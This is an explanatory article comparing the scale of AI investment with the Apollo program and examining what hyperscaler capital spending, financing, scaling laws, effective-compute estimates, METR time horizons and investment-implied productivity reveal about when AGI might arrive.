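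Customers are buying more computing power than the companies can supply. Chittum reports that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told investors, "We can fund this plan." This helps explain why the companies plan to increase capital spending again next year.

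The AI labs' revenue has grown even faster. Anthropic's rose from an annual rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The company still could not serve everyone. In April its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing power in the near term. Its main evidence is that lenders committed almost $50 billion for Anthropic's data centers and chips, including $34.5 billion for the chips, and that much of the total was committed before the jump in revenue. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of those chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stops paying.

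That arrangement shows that lenders have plenty of money, but not that most of them trust Anthropic to repay it. They lent only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, and charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. The rate was higher partly because those lenders would also be repaid last. If many labs failed at once, suppliers such as Broadcom would have to pay on several guarantees just as their own sales were falling.

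### The case that it will slow

Skeptics doubt that AI will earn enough to justify its cost. In *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)*, Zitron (2026) argues that hyperscalers are making little cash from AI and may be losing money on it. He also estimates that OpenAI supplies around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. If so, much of that revenue depends on a company that needs investors' money to pay its bills, which makes rapid cloud growth weaker evidence of lasting demand than it would be if thousands of profitable businesses were paying.

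Growth is also slowing in the older businesses that have funded the boom. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported its results, the worst day in its history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported, so investors were still willing to reward heavy spending at some companies.

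Others think lenders will set the limit. Brill (2026), who manages bond investments at Invesco, suggests in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck, with a gigawatt of data center capacity costing as much as $50 billion. In the Fed's fall survey of 23 banks, funds and other market participants, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

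Shortages of power and chips can hold spending down even when money is available. A Stanford course page identifies electricity as the tightest limit, with rough figures of 15% annual growth for energy capacity and 45% for chip production. Builders have found ways around the limit at individual sites. The record for power capacity at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Shortages mostly delay spending. They may even prolong the boom, because companies cannot build far more capacity than customers want without enough electricity to run it.

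Apollo needed votes in Congress, and the closest equivalent for AI is local opposition to data centers. Residents in many parts of the United States have fought them over electricity bills, water, noise and land. Data Center Watch, a research group that follows these disputes, had counted $64 billion of blocked or delayed projects by early 2025. That is less than a tenth of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone. Builders can often move to another county, so opposition will probably matter most where it affects state laws or electricity prices.

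### Forecasts through 2030

Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to be about 3% of American GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025 (Slok, *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, 2026). Slok is chief economist at Apollo Global Management, which lends to AI projects. The ratings agency S&P expects six companies to spend more than $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030 (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026).

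At a constant share of GDP, spending would grow only as fast as the economy after 2027, perhaps 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, compared with about 70% recently. The consensus forecast therefore implies that rapid growth will soon stop, leaving a plateau somewhat like Apollo's from 1964 to 1967. However, analysts have little information about 2029 and may be extending their 2027 estimates. Their average forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

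The cash shortage would ease quickly if spending stopped growing. Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers to spend over $1.2 trillion in 2027, with operating cash flow of about $1 trillion. If spending then stayed level and cash flow kept growing by 23% a year, cash flow would roughly cover spending in 2028. If spending grew by another 70% instead, the companies would need to raise about $800 billion from outside that year. Spending could stay at the 2027 level for years, but it probably cannot keep growing at the recent pace beyond 2028 unless revenue also grows faster.

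### How each kind of spending ends

One government paid for Apollo, and it could end the program with a few budget decisions once astronauts had landed. It canceled the last missions even though NASA had already bought the rockets, because the main purpose had been to reach the Moon first. Schultze's memo shows that officials also considered giving up the deadline before NASA met it. They kept the goal of a landing, which Schultze described as set "in concrete," because Kennedy had made a public promise that anyone could check.

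AI companies have made no comparable promise, so their investors can stop before anyone builds AGI. Similarly, telecommunications companies' investment in fiber-optic cable and other equipment peaked at 1.2% of GDP around 2000 and then collapsed, although people went on to use far more internet capacity. The investors had been right about the technology, but it took longer to pay off than they expected.

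Spending can also continue indefinitely without AGI if businesses find today's kinds of AI useful enough. Cloud companies would then keep replacing their chips every few years, much as electric utilities replace worn-out equipment. Apollo could not have continued that way because it had no customers paying for trips to the moon.

Each company sets its own AI budget and fears losing customers to the others if it cuts back alone, so no single decision would end AI spending, and an early stop is less likely. But the companies watch the same markets and borrow from many of the same lenders, so they could all cut back together. Slok calculates that spending is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year and warns that it could fall as fast. A one-year fall of that size would exceed Apollo's peak share of GDP, which took most of a decade to disappear.

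The companies would also have to keep paying for some things they no longer wanted. NASA could let Apollo's contracts run out because Congress approved money one year at a time, whereas the hyperscalers have signed leases and purchase agreements that extend into the 2030s. Morgan Stanley's analysts warn that if supply catches up with demand early, the companies may have to pay for surplus capacity or renegotiate. Some of the losses would fall on the insurers, pension funds and private lenders that hold the debt.

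## What does the scale of AI investment show about when AGI will arrive?

The size of AI investment helps predict how much computing power developers will have in a few years. It does not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs or whether it also needs something else. Spending ten times as much lets developers reach a given amount of training compute less than two years sooner, while estimates of how much AGI needs differ by a factor of more than a trillion.

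### Why money might matter more for AI than for Apollo

The best argument for treating the spending as evidence about when AGI will arrive is that AI developers have measured how computing power affects their models. NASA had no such measurements when its leaders disagreed about whether Holmes's extra $400 million would lead to an earlier Moon landing.

Developers usually track a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls predictably, following a power law, as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. At that rate, developers need ten times as much compute for each further 11% or so reduction in loss.

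A lab can therefore train several small models, extend the line, and predict the loss of a far more expensive model before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls loss an excellent research tool for this reason. Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text.

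The curves do not predict when a model will be able to do a particular job. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer can know what its next model will score without knowing whether the model will be able to run a company.

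### Effective compute

Money is only one of the things that improve models. Chips get cheaper, and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. Forecasters combine all three into effective compute, the number of operations that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some earlier year:

E = S × P × A

Here S is spending on computing, P is operations per dollar, and A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much more each operation achieves than it did in the base year. If spending grows by 70% a year, operations per dollar grow by 30% and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3 × 3, or about 6.6, a year.

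*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company might measure A. Suppose the company's best model took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2025, and its next one took 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If matching the new model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, the new methods are about three times as efficient.

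Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient vary. Epoch AI researchers calculated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they increased efficiency about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The largest models in the study used less than a millionth of GPT-4's training compute, so the result may not hold for the largest AI models.

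The prices customers pay have fallen even faster. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That figure covers running models rather than training them.

The three factors also affect one another. Some methods improve efficiency much more at large scale than at small scale, so a lab gets their full benefit only if it also buys more chips. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Part of the growth in A therefore depends on spending and would slow if spending slowed.

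### What a national project could train

Berg and Ho calculated in four steps how large a training run the US government could afford if it spent $244 billion a year on AI, the same share of GDP as NASA's budget at its peak.

1. Three years of spending, with chips improving by 30% a year and four-fifths of the money going to hardware, buys as much as $779 billion would at first-year prices: 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion.
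2. Each of those dollars buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, for a total of 1.7 × 10²².
3. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips could perform 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.
4. In practice they would achieve 40% of that, but using less precise numbers would double their speed. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such a project would need the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find the power, and settled on an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027.

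They put the smaller figure about two years ahead of trend, but the lead depends on where the trend line starts. Grok 3, the largest model at the time, came out in February 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If training compute grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029, and the lead would be a little over a year.

The amount of money would not have been unusual, because Berg and Ho expected American spending on AI hardware to average about $230 billion a year anyway. Most of the lead comes from using the country's chips to train one model instead of dividing them among competitors and customers. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the chips would by itself bring progress forward by about a year.

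The calculation also uses NASA's peak share of GDP. At Apollo's own, smaller peak share, the project would reach each level four to five months later. Private companies have since passed even the larger budget of $244 billion. The four hyperscalers plan about three times that amount in capital expenditure for 2026, though they are not pooling it.

### How many years money can buy

A simple rule converts extra money into time. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a developer suddenly gets m times as much as it would have had, it reaches any given level earlier by

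t = log m / log g

With fourfold annual growth, spending ten times as much saves log 10 / log 4, or 1.7 years. The table also shows the time saved if the target is a level of effective compute and methods improve threefold a year, which makes g 12.

| Extra money | Time saved, compute growing 4-fold a year | Time saved, effective compute growing 12-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
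| 10 times | 20 months | 11 months |
| 17 times | 25 months | 14 months |
| 100 times | 40 months | 22 months |

Extra money saves less time when progress is fast, because developers would soon reach the same level without it. The third row uses the ratio of the hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure to Apollo's spending in its peak year. On these assumptions, a developer with one-seventeenth of the money would be only one to two years behind.

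The rule assumes that ten times the money buys ten times the computing power. If the rush to buy chips raised their price by half, ten times the money would buy only 6.7 times the computing power, and the time saved at fourfold growth would fall from 20 months to 16.

### How much computing power does AGI need?

To predict from compute when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to know how much compute AGI requires. If it requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, growth of 12-fold a year would reach that level in under three years. If it requires a trillion times today's, the same growth would take 11 years, and fourfold growth would take 20. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore affects the predicted date much more than whether investment doubles.

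Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate in a 2020 draft report how much computation transformative AI would require, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimates on biology. The human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning everything an adult knows might take 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, reproducing all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors might take 10⁴¹.

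Cotra put other estimates between these "biological anchors", based on the size of the human genome and on how much data a neural network as large as the brain would need. She gave 5% weight to the lifetime anchor, 10% to the evolution anchor and most of the rest to the neural network estimates. She assumed that computing would get cheaper, that methods would improve, and that spending on one training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP, about twice Apollo's peak share. The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median estimate to about 2040.

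Yudkowsky objected that the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much an engineer needs, just as nobody could have predicted when airplanes would arrive from the energy a bird uses. GPT-4 gives his objection some support, because it used about 20 times the unadjusted lifetime estimate and was not transformative, though Cotra had considered that estimate unlikely to be right.

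Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, avoided the requirement altogether in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors." He treated the search for AGI as a series of trials that had all failed so far. If the first trial had probability p of succeeding and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (n + 1/p)

Suppose each year since AI research began as a field in 1956 counts as a trial, and the first trial had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4%. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the size of the largest training run, as a trial. These inputs were growing quickly, so there were many more trials per year. His overall estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

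In this method, investment matters only through its growth. An increase from $10 million to $100 million adds as many trials as one from $10 billion to $100 billion, so it makes no difference whether AI spending is larger than Apollo's. By design, the method also excludes what AI systems can do, which made more sense in 2021 than it does now.

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have relied more on current systems, and most forecast when AI will take over AI research. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, partly extrapolated the length of software tasks that models could complete. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a simpler eight-parameter model, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes* (2026).

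The newest forecasts are much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a capability close to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

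Lifland and colleagues reached these dates partly by extending trends in AI's research judgment, in how much more productive staff say AI makes them, and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. Most of these simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their older, more detailed model many times and kept the runs that matched the latest evidence. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

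That evidence was METR's November 2026 estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably caused about 80% of the acceleration. Even in the fastest version of the older model, the chance of so much acceleration by then was less than 4%. News about budgets played little part in the revision. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

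### When spending stops outgrowing the economy

If AI spending levels off as a share of GDP, as analysts expect, its growth will drop from about 70% a year to perhaps 5%. The table shows how long a tenfold increase in effective compute would take at each growth rate, assuming chips keep improving by 30% a year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending grows 5% a year |
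| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.9 years | 7.4 years |
| 2-fold | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |

The slowdown would be mild if methods kept improving threefold a year. But researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments, so methods would probably improve more slowly too. If they improved only twofold a year, a tenfold increase would take 2.3 years instead of 1.2.

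A plateau would also lower the chance of AGI in a given year. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs somewhere between today's effective compute and 10 billion times as much, and considers each factor of ten in that range equally likely. At present growth rates, the chance is about 8% a year. Once the plateau begins, it falls to between 4% and 6%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought developers were using up one-time gains in spending and hardware, so AGI would come either within about a decade or possibly much later.

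Some work also takes a fixed amount of time regardless of the budget. Before a very large training run, developers do smaller ones to find problems, and each depends on the results of the last. If a lab needs four such runs of three months each, they take a year even if the lab can afford to do a hundred at once. Berg and Ho give this as a reason a national project might fall short of their estimate, and suggest it helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

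### Progress that spending does not explain

OpenAI's models show how loosely spending and progress can be connected. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. After pretraining, the first stage of training, OpenAI tested how well each model predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

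Capital expenditure was growing rapidly during the slow period. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. The models nevertheless became much more capable, mainly because of reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

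Money still contributed to that progress, since reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power. But researchers first had to find a version that worked well, and nobody could have predicted from a budget when they would. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

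The sudden fall in loss in 2026 is harder to explain. Under a power law, steady growth in compute should make loss fall a little more slowly each year. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to grow nearly 20,000-fold a year to make loss fall seven times as fast without better methods. If it had been growing by only 20% a year, growth of a little under fourfold a year would have been enough.

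In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher gw (2026) thinks something like the second case happened. On this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If this account is right, the steep fall is partly a delayed result of earlier spending and may not continue.

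The break could also be partly a flaw in the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Two broad indexes of capability show no matching break. On December 5, METR researchers proposed, as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which loss does not measure (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

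There is a similar dispute about Anthropic. If AI is already speeding up research there, progress could accelerate without more money. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He also takes it as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large speedup, though he thinks such a shortage could slow progress later.

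A blogger offers a simpler explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has had one such acceleration, so Anthropic may have made the same improvement in training a year after OpenAI. The timing fits both explanations, and the evidence that could decide between them is mostly redacted.

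### METR's time horizons

METR also measures what finished models can do, which avoids the problems with loss. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

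At that rate, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 22 months, or the fall of 2028. The trend has held while spending grew and chips and methods improved, so a slowdown in any of the three could delay that date.

Measurement errors matter less than one might expect. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error could still make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current rate horizons grow by that much in just over four months. A different problem is that equal multiples of task length do not always represent equal progress. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than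 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger concern is that the tests may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares their results with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. If AI improved as fast at real work as it does on METR's tests, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly at real work and that the gap is growing.

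METR also found weaknesses in AI models' judgment in its newer tests. The models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so more money will not necessarily bring equal progress on the other tasks AGI would have to do.

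### What investors seem to believe

Spending might indicate what well-informed people expect, even if it cannot cause AGI by a predictable date. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used capital expenditure to work out how much more productive AI would have to become for the investment to break even.

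The economists began with the $155 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested in 2022. They assumed that a quarter of the companies' equipment wears out each year and that the 2022 spending just replaced it, which implies that the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 through 2027, the same five companies will invest about $2,452 billion, including Wachter and Wachter's own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. In their model, a company whose equipment becomes x times as productive wants x times as much of it, and then has to replace a quarter of the larger stock each year. That gives

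x = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

The managers are therefore investing as if AI had made their AI businesses about 2.7 times as productive. If equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet expects of its servers, the same formula gives 2.3.

A 2.7-fold gain is large but far smaller than many people expect from AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Wachter and Wachter estimate that his prediction would require the AI sector to grow 22-fold from its 2027 size, equivalent to about three more 2.7-fold gains in succession. The companies can justify their current investment without expecting nearly that much growth.

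The paper also assumes the timing of further breakthroughs rather than inferring it. It assigns a 50% chance to another 2.7-fold gain in 2029 and again in 2030, because 50% represents the greatest uncertainty. The resulting scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. The economists support the assumed dates partly with existing AGI forecasts, so citing the paper as independent evidence for those dates would be circular.

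The scale of investment is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because a large gain can justify the same spending as a smaller but more likely one. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold gain makes companies want 78% more equipment. By the same formula, a 25% chance of a 4.9-fold gain would have the same effect. Someone who sees only the spending cannot tell which of the two the managers expect.

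The managers may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter give two reasons why investment could overstate the real gain. Companies can all be too optimistic at once, as telecommunications companies were in the 1990s. They can also overinvest in a race where each hopes to win most of the market, although not all of them can. The economists calculated the implied gain separately for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and got results from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Investment could also understate the gain if companies are too cautious.

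### Two readings of the same spending

People who see the spending as a sign that AGI is near have a reasonable case. Training compute can't keep growing this fast for long, so if computing power is what matters, AGI is unusually likely to arrive in the next few years. The companies also see their unreleased models and internal research before outsiders do, so Sekhon's expectation that AI will soon improve itself deserves some weight, even though he expects to profit from the investment.

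Others accept the same figures but expect AGI later. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong design for AGI. If he is right, more chips will mainly produce better language models. Naam thinks AI is less capable at work than its benchmark scores suggest.

Forecasts vary widely even though the spending is public. Wachter and Wachter cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where in March 2026 the median forecast for AGI was about 2028 and half the forecasts fell between late 2026 and 2031. They also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. The two dates are not directly comparable, because the researchers answered before most of the recent investment and were asked about a more demanding goal.

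The Metaculus median had been about 2060 four years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the five companies' annual capital expenditure rose almost fivefold, and AI models went from writing short passages of code to completing some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Forecasters could see both changes, so the shift in their dates does not show that they were responding to the spending.
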